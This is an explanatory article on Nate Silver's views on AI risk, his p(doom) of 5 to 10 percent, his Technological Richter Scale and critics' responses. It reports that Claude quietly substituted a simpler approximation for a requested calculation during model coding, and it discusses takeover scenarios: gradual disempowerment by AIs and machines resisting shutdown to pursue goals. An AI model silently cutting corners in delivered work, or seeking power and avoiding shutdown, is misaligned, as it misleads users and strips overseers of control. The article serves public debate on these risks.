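# Silver Bulletin: Nate Silver on AI risk, p(doom) and the politics of AI

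## What Silver Bulletin is and how AI came into it

Silver Bulletin is a Substack newsletter written mostly by Nate Silver, an American statistician and journalist best known for forecasting US presidential elections. It has been Silver's main job since 2023, when he left FiveThirtyEight, the data-journalism site he had founded fifteen years earlier. The newsletter mostly covers elections and sports, with a few posts a year on artificial intelligence. Judging by those posts and his 2024 book *On the Edge*, Silver thinks AI has a real chance of ending in catastrophe (he has put it at roughly 5 to 10 percent) and that it will change society a great deal even if it doesn't. He also thinks that neither the companies building it nor their critics on the left are handling it well.

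### From baseball and poker to a newsletter

Silver's first well-known forecasting system was PECOTA, which covered baseball players. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it won him credibility with baseball fans before he turned to politics. In the same years he earned much of his living from online poker, until a 2006 federal law pushed most of the online game out of the United States. Silver has said the law was one of the things that got him interested in Congress.

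In 2008 he started FiveThirtyEight, named after the number of votes in the Electoral College, and applied his baseball approach to polling. Silver combined many polls, where other outlets reported the latest one. He weighted each by the pollster's past performance and adjusted for demographics and earlier voting patterns. He called 49 of the 50 states correctly in 2008 and all 50 in 2012 (Fortune, 2023). Those scores made him famous, but counting correct calls is an odd way to grade probabilistic forecasts, and it worked against him in 2016.

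Silver took FiveThirtyEight from *The New York Times* to the sports network ESPN in 2013. ESPN's parent company, Disney, moved it to ABC News in 2018, as ESPN tried to distance itself from political commentary. Nieman Lab's *Disney is shrinking FiveThirtyEight and Nate Silver and his models are leaving* (2023) traces that history and reports that ABC laid off about two-thirds of the staff on April 25, 2023, as part of wider cuts at Disney. Silver prepared to leave when his contract ran out that summer.

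Disney owned the "FiveThirtyEight" trademark, but Silver owned the election models, which mattered more. He had only licensed them to Disney, for a term that expired with his contract. He also owned a few sports models, though Disney could keep a copy of those. In *Some personal news*, a post from early May 2023, Silver explained that he had designed his 2013 and 2018 contracts to keep his options open if something like this happened. Owning the election models allowed his newsletter, which had hardly any staff, to publish a presidential forecast in 2024 built on a model with a long public record. Disney later shut FiveThirtyEight down, and The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Blames Disney Bosses For 538's Demise* reports Silver's view that the company had never been much interested in running it as a business.

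The newsletter depends on reader subscriptions. Anyone can sign up free, but paying subscribers get full access to the midterm election model and some exclusive posts, such as *SBSQ #26* (Silver, 2025), an edition of Silver's regular question-and-answer column that discusses whether prediction markets make polls useless. The best figures on the business are in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* (Silver, 2025), which gives rates of change but no subscriber totals. Free and paid subscriptions combined rose 12 percent in 2025, while paid subscriptions fell 27 percent and subscription revenue fell 17 percent.

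That is a small post-election decline for the field. Search interest in FiveThirtyEight used to drop by 72 to 88 percent in the year after an election. The median Silver Bulletin post drew 283,000 page views, slightly more than in 2024. Three people worked on the newsletter, compared with about thirty at FiveThirtyEight, and the newsletter supplied around 80 percent of Silver's income. Apart from the election models, the college basketball tournament forecast was the biggest draw for subscribers.

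Axios' *Nate Silver joins prediction market startup as more people bet on news* (2024) reports another tie relevant to Silver's work on forecasting. In July 2024 Polymarket, a venture-backed prediction market, hired him as an adviser. People on such a market buy shares in an event, and the price implies a probability. If a share that pays a dollar when the event happens sells for 30 cents, the implied chance is about 30 percent. People traded more than $400 million on Polymarket in roughly the first half of 2024, and a popular bet in 2023 was on Sam Altman's fate at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

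Silver was still consulting for Polymarket at the end of 2025, which he discloses. He does criticize prediction markets, and in 2025 he wrote about their failure on the papal conclave, where the eventual winner had traded at around 1 percent. But he has a commercial interest in people taking market odds seriously, which matters when he relies on those odds.

### *On the Edge*, the River and the Village

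Silver came to write about AI through a book about gambling. By the time of the layoffs, he had spent much of two years on it and had interviewed, by his own estimate, 160 or 170 people. His May 2023 list of its subjects already included existential risk and artificial intelligence, along with poker, sports betting, venture capital and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Penguin Press published *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* in August 2024. ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power* notes that the 2025 paperback has a new foreword.

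The book starts with poker and closes with a long argument about AI, in a chapter called "Termination" that is numbered with an infinity sign. Silver talked to people with differing views on AI, including Altman, the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the philosopher William MacAskill, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

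This cast belongs to a community Silver calls the River. He sorts its members' traits into two clusters, cognitive and personality. Cognitively, Riverians think analytically and abstractly, and they are good at "decoupling", which means judging a claim apart from its context, including who makes it and whom it helps. In personality, they are competitive, critical, independent-minded to the point of contrariness, and comfortable with risk.

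Silver also draws the River as a map:

- Upriver are the intellectuals, including the effective altruists and the rationalists.
- Midriver are Wall Street and Silicon Valley.
- Downriver are the casinos, the poker players and the sports bettors.
- Off to the side is the Archipelago, home of offshore gambling and much of crypto.

Silver considers himself a Riverian and spends time in these communities. He met the technology journalist Jasmine Sun at Manifest, a forecasting conference held at a rationalist venue in Berkeley, and has called it the nerdiest conference he has ever attended.

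The rival community is the Village, Silver's name for the left-of-center establishment in government, the media and academia. Harvard and *The New York Times* are typical institutions, and its politics are broadly those of the Democratic Party. Silver excludes some of the more quantitative academic fields, such as economics. He describes Villagers as warier of risk than Riverians and more concerned with context and with solidarity with their own side. Riverians find Villagers conformist and partisan, while Villagers see Riverians as arrogant and naive about politics. These are loose types, and Silver spent years working inside the Village's institutions and quarreling with them, which is the background to his account.

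His favorite illustration of the divide is his forecast for the 2016 election. On the eve of the vote, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning. Much of the Village considered the forecast a failure because Clinton, the favorite, lost. To a gambler, it looked like one of the best available, because events with a 29 percent chance should happen nearly three times in ten, and most other forecasters had put Trump's chances far lower. Betting markets gave him about 17 percent.

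The gambler's tool here is expected value (EV): multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Take a share that costs 17 cents and pays a dollar if Trump wins. For someone who trusts the 29 percent figure, the sum is

EV = 0.29 × $0.83 − 0.71 × $0.17 ≈ $0.12.

The buyer will probably lose the 17 cents. But the expected profit is about 70 percent of the stake, so a professional would make the bet every time. Someone who looks only at which candidate the model favored would miss this.

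The two Upriver groups that did most to put AI risk on the agenda also reason by expected value. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, often by comparing the expected value of charities or causes. The rationalists are a community around the online forum LessWrong who try to reason better and who worried about AI long before ChatGPT. The two groups overlap. In an expected-value calculation, even a small chance of a bad enough outcome counts heavily, which is a large part of why people in both groups took up human extinction as a practical problem. Silver is sympathetic to the method but has reservations about the people. In July 2024 he discussed the book on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), which covered Bankman-Fried's place in the River and a trait that effective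 altruists need to develop, among other topics.

The term p(doom) comes from the same circles and is partly a joke and partly technical. It means a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Some people count only human extinction as catastrophe. Silver's broader wording in January 2025 covered both the destruction of civilization and a dystopia caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

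Silver also refers repeatedly to superforecasters and the Technological Richter Scale. Superforecasters are people with outstanding measured records in forecasting contests, so their estimates are a natural check on anyone's p(doom). The Technological Richter Scale is Silver's own logarithmic scale, from 1 to 10, for how much a technology changes the world, whether or not it causes a catastrophe.

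### How much of the newsletter is about AI

Not much. In his review of 2025 Silver went through the year month by month and singled out nearly thirty posts as highlights. Two of them were about AI. The list below is not a complete index, but it gives a fair idea of how thinly the subject is spread:

- Early May 2023: *Some personal news* names AI and existential risk among the subjects of the coming book.
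- Early 2024: *Google abandoned "don't be evil" — and Gemini is the result* criticizes Google over its Gemini model.
- January 27, 2025: *It's time to come to grips with AI* argues that even a low-end forecast makes AI far more than a chatbot.
- May 2025: *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* reports what happened when Silver asked an OpenAI model to simulate a hand.
- April 2026: Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, by Silver's colleague Eli McKown-Dawson with a comment from Silver, looks at companies that use language models in place of survey respondents.
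- August 2026: *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026) is a long interview with Jasmine Sun about her reporting in Wisconsin and Michigan.
- November 24, 2026: a post arguing that AI is moving far too fast, which Silver (2026) introduced to readers as one that "does not mince words" in all but exact phrasing, and which calls the situation "increasingly unhinged."

At the end of 2025, Silver wrote that he wanted more posts outside politics and sports, mentioned "a considerable backlog of AI-related ideas," and raised the idea of reserving a slot in the middle of each month for something off-topic. By August 2026 he was conceding that there had "long been a deficiency" in the newsletter's coverage of AI, a subject that took up more and more of his attention even though he wrote about it only occasionally.

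Silver says that posts away from the main beats are often quite popular, so lack of reader interest doesn't seem to be the reason. But these posts take longer to prepare, and the 2026 calendar left little time for them, with the college basketball tournament in March, the soccer World Cup in summer, the midterms in November and the football season. Forecasts for these events also bring in the paying subscribers. In August, Silver estimated that he had spent about 700 hours on the models since March.

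Those hours did change his relationship with AI, because he spent them using Claude, Anthropic's model, and ChatGPT as coding assistants. A year earlier, he had used ChatGPT for simpler tasks on his 2025 basketball forecast. He had it match the names of 364 college teams across more than half a dozen data sources, each with its own abbreviations, and find the cities of arenas that had no location in his database. Checking the arena work took him about twenty minutes, while doing it by hand would have taken hours.

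By 2026 Silver estimated that AI made building a model perhaps 30 percent faster, and he used the time saved to improve his models or build more. He also said that AI copy-editing and fact-checking removed 70 or 80 percent of the errors in the newsletter's text.

Silver's experience with AI was mixed. While working on the World Cup model, he found that Claude had replaced a careful calculation of the probability of each possible score with a simpler approximation, and he caught it well before the model went live. Later, when he was stuck on the midterms model, he asked OpenAI's Sol to audit the code he had written with Claude. Sol made ten suggestions that Claude had missed, eight or nine of them useful, and he used Sol for the rest of the project.

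All of this is one user's testimony, and the percentages are plainly guesses. It is decent evidence of what the models can do in statistical programming, where Silver can tell a good answer from a bad one. It is much less relevant to his p(doom), which rests on the reporting for the book and on arguments about systems nobody had built yet.

By the autumn of 2026, AI had also begun to appear in Silver's election commentary. Newsweek's *Nate Silver’s midterm predictions on "end of the Trump era" and AI* (2026) reports on his appearance on Ezra Klein's podcast a week before the vote, in which he treated the midterms as an early test of how voters feel about AI and the data centers that power it.

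## How likely Silver thinks an AI catastrophe is, and who disagrees

In his January 2025 post *It's time to come to grips with AI*, Silver put the expert consensus on p(doom) at 5 to 10 percent, and his own view is in line with that. He thinks unlikely outcomes still deserve attention, as he did when he gave Trump a 29 percent chance of winning. He is neither a doomer, someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity, nor an accelerationist, someone who wants companies to build it as fast as they can.

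The position doesn't require much technical expertise. Silver doesn't build AI systems, and an outsider does well to start from what people in the field believe and depart from it only for a good reason. That works best if they agree with each other.

### Where the range comes from

The range most likely comes from surveys of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. In 2023 the group asked thousands of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent on two wordings of the question and 10 percent on a third.

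In *On the Edge*, Silver also discusses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, argued with each other and revised them, and the organizers paid for good ones. Nobody can wait until 2100 to settle a bet, so on the long-run questions they scored people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. These were the median forecasts on AI:

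| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years), AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Silver's 5 to 10 percent lies between the experts' estimates of the chance, by 2100, of extinction and of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. This is reasonable, since his definition of doom is wider than extinction but doesn't include every such disaster. The superforecasters' median for extinction was about an eighth of the experts', so "expert consensus" describes only one of the two groups.

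It's unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, while the AI experts know the subject but mostly have no forecasting record. In a later study by the same organizers, months of further discussion with AI safety advocates didn't close the gap either. Nearly all the superforecasters remained skeptical, with an average p(doom) of 0.12 percent. But the organizers had picked people who already disagreed, so this was not a poll of superforecasters in general.

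Silver criticizes the Village for ignoring what he calls the scientific consensus on AI risk. In a *Book review* on LessWrong, Peter McCluskey, an investor who took part in the tournament, objects to the word "consensus". He points out that experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue, what that would look like, and even whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. But he agrees with Silver that no earlier invention has alarmed experts in this way.

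McCluskey also disputes Silver's claim that the tournament's two camps "really didn't get along." He got on well with the people he disagreed with, who seemed to him sane and fairly competent, and he thinks they differed over a few very important factual claims. If he's right, personal hostility can't explain the gap in the table. But this is one person's experience, and a participant from the skeptical side complained that most of the worried forecasters had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and that the format made it hard to get into the details.

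Silver listened carefully to Yudkowsky for the book and, as McCluskey summarizes it, found him a bit too much of a hedgehog, meaning someone who sees everything through one big idea. Silver would rather spread belief over several models of how AI might turn out, and he recommends the more uncertain views of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The risk can still be substantial under this approach. Someone who gives 10 percent of the weight to a model in which doom is nearly certain has a p(doom) of almost 10 percent before counting the other models.

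The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is suspicious of such estimates. He jokes that people who find the question too tangled can always make up a number. His example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. Harford's suspicion is reasonable, because Silver could base his 29 percent for Trump on how far polls had missed in past elections, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Still, comparing the numbers shows that Hubinger is much more worried than Silver, because he gives a similar chance to a worse event with a deadline.

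Silver had little reason to raise his p(doom) in 2025. That August, on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies*, he said AI had progressed slightly less over the past year than he had expected, at about the 40th percentile. His tone had changed by November 24, 2026, when he introduced that day's post by calling it "insane" for the labs to race toward "recursive superintelligence" (AI that builds its own smarter successors) without a confident plan for controlling it. He gave no new p(doom). His estimate may have gone up, or he may think a 5 to 10 percent risk is already insane to run without a plan.

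### The Technological Richter Scale

In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the book's definition of each level of Silver's scale (TRS) and disputes several of them.

Silver borrows two features from earthquakes. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole number stands for ten times the impact of the one below. Frequency runs the other way, with about ten 6s for every 7. (A seismologist would add that a full step means ten times the shaking but about thirty-two times the energy, though nothing in Silver's argument depends on that.)

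The bottom half of the scale covers things most people never notice. A half-formed thought in the shower is a 1, and a better way to brine a chicken that only one family knows about is a 2. A 5 is a hit within its own category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. From there the levels are:

| Level | What qualifies | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, with some effects outside its field | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
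| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the whole planet | AI taking humans' place as the dominant force on Earth |

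A new epoch ranks four levels above a Post-it note, a factor of 10,000. Silver admits that nuclear weapons fit oddly at 9, since they barely affect daily life in a superpower. He includes them on expected-value grounds, because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

Silver then charts how good or bad the outcome might be if AI ends up at each level. The middle levels have a range of possible outcomes. At level 10 the outcome is either very good or very bad, and he gives each about even odds.

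Those odds can be combined with his p(doom), in a sum that is not Silver's own. Suppose that all the doom lies at level 10. Then

p(doom) = P(AI reaches level 10) × P(bad outcome at level 10).

If the last term is 0.5, a p(doom) of 5 percent implies a 10 percent chance of reaching level 10, and a p(doom) of 10 percent implies a 20 percent chance. Someone with these numbers thinks AI will probably stay below level 10, at odds between four to one and nine to one.

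The assumptions are crude. AI could do terrible damage at level 9, as nuclear weapons could. If two percentage points of the p(doom) come from level 9, the implied chance of level 10 drops to between 6 and 16 percent. But some of the bad outcomes at level 10 might fall short of doom, in which case the chance of reaching it would have to be higher. The calculation also sets no time limit, and reaching level 10 is less likely in ten years than in a hundred. The chart comes from a 2024 book and the range from a 2025 post, and Silver may have changed his mind in between.

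### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz likes the scale and agrees that level 10 leads to one extreme or the other, but he thinks the odds there are "definitely against us." He argues that once AIs are smarter, cheaper and faster than humans, every person, company and country will be under pressure to hand decisions over to them, because those who refuse will lose to those who don't. Control then passes to the AIs step by step, leaving humans unable to earn resources or compete for power. He thinks this could happen without any AI malfunctioning or hating people, and even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted, which he doesn't think anyone should assume.

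The argument depends on people failing to agree on limits, which is plausible but far from certain. Mowshowitz allows that he may be wrong, and much of his hope for level 10 depends on that. He doesn't estimate the odds, so his argument gives a reason to think 50/50 is too optimistic but no figure to use instead.

His second objection is that AI is unlikely to stop at level 9. An AI that mattered as much as fire or agriculture could probably help build something smarter than humans, and a 10 would follow soon after. McCluskey similarly notes that almost nobody he knows of expects AI to land between 8.5 and 9.5 in the next few decades.

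If there is no stable level 9, the probability Silver assigns to it has to move to other levels. If that probability were 20 percent, a figure used only for illustration, moving half of it to level 10 would add ten points to the chance of getting there. At even odds of doom at level 10, that would add five points to p(doom), doubling it for someone who started at 5 percent.

The objection about blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, is smaller but harder to answer. Silver puts it in the 7s, alongside credit cards and social media, while Mowshowitz would give it a low 6 at best. In a poll of Mowshowitz's followers, it lost badly to various technologies in the 6s. He also cites an estimate by Claude that microwave ovens, which Silver rates at 6, have saved $4.5 trillion worth of time. The total market value of crypto was about $2 trillion. This is weak evidence, but the disagreement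 is itself a problem for the scale, on which one full point is a factor of ten. If two well-informed people can differ by that much about a technology that has been around since 2009, their ratings of future AI could be much further apart.

### Whether the dispute is about how capable AI will become

Mowshowitz thinks most people who expect things to turn out fine are predicting that AI will stop well short of a 10, not that humanity would survive one. He wishes they would say so.

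This fits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent skeptics whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The technologies they call normal include electricity and the internet, both of which Silver gives as examples of an 8. When GPT-4 was still the standard, Mowshowitz already considered an 8 certain even if AI made no further major advances. So the two sides roughly agree on the minimum but disagree about how far beyond that AI can go.

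The tournament's forecasts partly support this. The experts' median for catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio fell from 200 to about eight. The 2030 ratios are shaky, because nobody can really tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. But falling ratios are what one would expect if the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI will become powerful.

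This explanation can't account for a p(doom) above 50 percent. Silver's chart shows even odds of doom at level 10 and no doom below it, so even someone certain that AI will reach level 10 would put p(doom) at 50 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, could accept the chart and give level 10 a chance of 40 to 67 percent. Yudkowsky thinks doom is much more likely than not, so his estimate doesn't fit the chart.

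The superforecasters' low estimate raises a similar problem. If their 0.38 percent came entirely from doubts about capability, they would have to give level 10 less than a 1 percent chance by 2100. It seems more likely that many of them also think humans would be hard to wipe out, or that people would fix problems as they came up. Some skeptics make this second argument directly, saying that estimates of AI risk assume capabilities will grow while safety does not improve, even though companies work on making their products controllable as a normal part of development.

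The psychologist Steven Pinker disagrees with people who worry that AI would seek power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't supply the goals, so a machine could be far smarter than people without having the goal of dominating them. The usual reply is that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Pinker (2026) argued against Alexander's estimate in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the example of the AI 2027 scenario that Alexander helped write. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

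Much of the disagreement between Silver and the skeptics is about AI's capabilities. Capabilities explain less of his disagreement with people like Yudkowsky, who are mainly more pessimistic than he is about what happens once AI is smarter than humans. A few others disagree because they wouldn't mind if AI replaced humanity.

### Going ahead, slowing down or stopping

Silver has aired the most pessimistic view on Risky Business, the podcast he hosts with the writer and poker player Maria Konnikova. In the episode *Society is betting on AI and the outcomes aren’t looking good*, they interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. Soares wants a complete stop to AI development. This is hardly radical given his premise that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because no possible benefit could justify that. Someone with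 a p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent would still have to weigh the benefits against the risk.

By late 2026, people with less extreme views were also asking for delay. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Kmele Foster, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*, 2026). In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AIs might take over within six to twelve months (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, 2026). He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

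Silver argues for going ahead because holding back has downsides too. He fears stagnation, in which growth and invention slow and problems that better technology could have solved stay unsolved. This would be worse for people who are poor or sick than for people who are already comfortable and can wait longer. When Silver discussed the book with 80,000 Hours, one topic was whether it is selfish to slow AI down.

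In expected-value terms, the benefits don't have to be enormous. Let G be the gain if AI goes well, L the loss if it goes badly and p the chance of doom. Going ahead beats standing still when

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the gain from AI going well has to be more than a nineteenth of the loss from a catastrophe for building it to be worth the risk. At 10 percent, the gain has to be more than a ninth of the loss. The required gain is smaller still if not building AI means stagnation.

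But Silver doesn't think expected value settles every bet. In the same interview, he said a sensible gambler maximizes expected returns while keeping the risk of ruin very low. He faulted Bankman-Fried for ignoring the risk of ruin. Bankman-Fried had said he would repeatedly press a button that had a 50 percent chance of destroying the world and otherwise made it slightly more than twice as good. Silver puts the risk from AI much lower, at 5 to 10 percent, but that is still not a very low risk of ruin. To justify taking that risk under his own rule, he needs to show either that stagnation would also be ruinous or that waiting wouldn't make AI safer.

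Mowshowitz thinks little of the argument that humanity has to gamble on transformational AI because its other options are worse. In a list of thirteen kinds of argument that such AI will turn out fine, ordered roughly from better to worse, he puts it seventh and calls it more or less the point of no return, after which the arguments "get a lot worse." He has little hope that people will decide not to build it, but he thinks they should still consider postponing it until they are ready. The alternative to going ahead now would then be a delay, which would lose some years of growth. If the delay cut the chance of doom from 10 percent to 5, it would be worthwhile as long as the lost growth was worth less than a twentieth of everything at stake.

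## Whether the people building AI can be trusted with the bet

Most of the people who decide whether AI companies go ahead or wait come from the River. Silver thinks Riverians reason well, and he wishes governments weighed pros and cons the way they do. But he thinks they tend to overrate their skill, especially after a run of wins.

In poker, tilt means playing emotionally in a way that lowers expected value. Most people associate it with losing, but Silver told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group that grew out of effective altruism, that "winners' tilt" can be just as bad. The best player in the world might have a one in 1,000 chance of winning a World Series of Poker event with 10,000 entrants. That is ten times the average player's chance, but whoever wins has still been very lucky. Someone who makes two unpopular bets and wins both gets the money and the pleasure of proving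 people wrong, and Silver compared the effect to a drug. He named Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as possible cases.

Suppose a thousand founders each make two bets, each with a one in ten chance of success. About ten founders will win both and look like geniuses to outsiders, even if none has any special skill. The heads of the AI labs may not have succeeded by luck alone, but their past wins are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, especially for a bet that nobody has made before.

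Mowshowitz, who came to forecasting through sports betting, thinks Silver is too kind to this part of the River in *On the Edge*. In his *Book review*, he says he caught no mistakes in the gambling chapters, but he thinks that in the business chapters Silver accepted too much of the story Silicon Valley tells outsiders and credited its investors and founders with more of a good gambler's virtues than they have.

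### Bankman-Fried and the coin flip

Silver's main example of a Riverian gone wrong is Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a judge sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. Silver interviewed him five or six times, before, during and after the bankruptcy. *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) quotes Silver calling Bankman-Fried "terrible at risk assessment" and also willing to gamble everything.

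The button that Bankman-Fried said he would keep pressing comes from a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. Silver remembers the odds as 50/50, while the Cato Institute's *Book review* has a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of ending all life. The logic is the same in both versions. Call the world's present value 1 and the slight extra beyond doubling in Silver's version ε. One press is then worth

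EV = 0.5 × (2 + ε) + 0.5 × 0 = 1 + ε/2.

This is more than 1, so a person who cares only about expected value presses the button. If the world survives, the same sum applies to the new, better world, so that person presses again. The trouble is that the world has to survive every press:

| Presses | Chance of survival at 50/50 | Chance of survival at 51/49 | Value if the world survives (51/49) | Expected value (51/49) |
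|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

After ten presses on Cowen's terms, the expected value has risen by 22 percent, but all of that value comes from the roughly 1-in-840 chance that the world survives. With more presses, the expected value keeps rising and the chance of survival falls toward zero.

Professional gamblers' standard method for sizing such bets is the Kelly criterion, which Silver mentioned to Wiblin but did not explain. It gives the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, that stake is 2p − 1 of the bankroll, or 2 percent at 51/49. Bankman-Fried was willing to stake 100 percent every time. Pressing the button stakes the whole world, with no option to stake only 2 percent, so a Kelly bettor would not press it.

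A simpler reason for caution with money is that a second billion dollars is less useful than the first. Silver says Bankman-Fried didn't accept this in his own case, because he claimed he would give it all away and had ambitions that could absorb any amount. Wiblin found that crazy, since even a donor runs out of good things to fund. Wiblin is right about money, but his objection doesn't apply to the button, because the prize there is a world that is twice as *good*. Refusing that bet requires giving up maximizing expected value in at least some cases, as Silver does with his rule about ruin.

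Wiblin had assumed that Bankman-Fried was talking as people do in philosophy seminars. Silver thought Bankman-Fried was fairly serious, because he kept saying similar things, including that people who won't risk ruining their lives are wimps. In his *Book review*, McCluskey says he thinks Bankman-Fried was mostly competent but that early success had made him wildly overconfident, which sounds a lot like winners' tilt.

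FTX, however, failed after Bankman-Fried used customers' deposits to cover crypto losses at his trading firm, Alameda Research, not on a fair coin flip. Wiblin suggested that the real fault might have been in Bankman-Fried's values, since a decent person's calculation would have put a huge penalty on stealing. Silver emphasized bad judgment. Months before the trial, Silver asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take a plea deal with a two-year sentence, and Bankman-Fried said he'd have to think about it. Silver also guesses that Bankman-Fried added 10 or 15 years to his sentence by insisting on testifying.

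This account is a little convenient for the River, because one can say that any gambler who goes broke calculated badly. It also covers only half the problem. Bankman-Fried did misjudge odds, but even with the odds judged correctly, his willingness to be ruined follows from expected-value arithmetic if nothing else limits it.

### What Silver holds against effective altruism

Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and Silver thinks the movement should have learned a lot from its experience with him. Silver admires much of the movement's work. He guesses that a dollar spent on malaria nets in Africa does something like 100,000 times as much good as a dollar given to Harvard's endowment. But he is less impressed by how effective altruists check their own thinking.

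Poker players lose money when they misjudge the odds, which teaches them the limits of models and a healthy distrust of other people. Effective altruists have less at stake personally and get less of this feedback. Silver says people can start out calling a number a rough guess and later become too committed to it. That does little harm while there are easy wins like malaria nets, but once only small advantages remain, a small error in the model can turn a good bet into a bad one. The same worry applies to any p(doom), including Silver's, since nobody gets feedback on it in time to improve.

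He also finds effective altruists and rationalists too trusting. He thinks their world is so small that its intellectual history could mostly be told through ten or twelve people, and that it could use more outside views. The book quotes a description of effective altruism in 2022 as "the world's biggest trust bubble," which Silver attributes to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Silver argues, partly from game theory, that in a world of eight billion people, somebody will eventually exploit any group that assumes good faith and doesn't defend itself.

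Some people in the movement, including Scott Alexander, have replied that nobody could have foreseen a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver disagrees, because there were warning signs in Bankman-Fried's main business. Several early colleagues had quit Alameda, including co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, who thought he was a liability. But McCluskey points out that Silver saw no advance sign of crimes, only signs that FTX might collapse. So it seems fairer to blame effective altruists for relying so heavily on a donor who talked openly about accepting ruin than for missing the fraud.

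Silver's philosophical objection is to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and especially to its strict impartiality, which gives a stranger's well-being the same weight as a friend's. He asks readers whether it would be moral to painlessly kill the ten people who matter most to them in order to save eleven random people. A strict utilitarian has to say yes, and McCluskey admits he's too selfish to agree. But the example is better evidence against utilitarianism as a whole than against impartiality, because many people who think strangers matter equally would still refuse, believing it is wrong to kill anyone for a net gain of one life.

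McCluskey's main reply is that effective altruism is less utilitarian in practice than Silver makes it sound. A few committed utilitarians, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, helped start the movement, but they have mostly stuck to writing philosophy. The people who choose where to donate and which charities to found tend to reject pure utilitarianism. They are closer to the "moral parliament," an approach that weighs several ethical theories in each decision, which Silver also prefers. McCluskey usually calls himself an effective altruist and Silver doesn't, and McCluskey suspects the main difference is which wing of the movement each is looking at. Wiblin gave a similar account of the movement's early days, when he saw it as an attempt to keep the good part of utilitarianism and drop the rest.

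If they're right, Silver's argument about impartiality applies only to a fairly small group. His complaint about trust still holds, because people can be too trusting under any ethical theory. As a remedy, he would like to see several separate teams compete, perhaps with the people who work on existential risk in a different organization from those who work on global poverty.

### Altman and the OpenAI board

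In *On the Edge*, Silver connects FTX to AI by asking what would happen if someone who could fail that badly with a crypto exchange had "potentially civilization-altering technology" instead. The natural comparison is with Sam Altman, whom Silver interviewed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

Altman also reasoned in terms of expected value. Silver reports that Altman said misaligned AI could be catastrophic for civilization, but that the risk was worth taking because AI would probably also end global poverty and lengthen lives. Silver doesn't think Altman would flip Bankman-Fried's coin at 50/50, though one of Silver's sources thought Altman might at 90/10.

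That would still be an enormous gamble, and a 10 percent chance of disaster is the top of Silver's own range for AI. Repetition makes it worse here as well. At 90/10 the world has a 59 percent chance of surviving five flips and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. If each new generation of models is a fresh flip, a risk that looks tolerable once doesn't stay tolerable. (Real generations aren't independent in the way coin flips are, since developers can learn from each one.)

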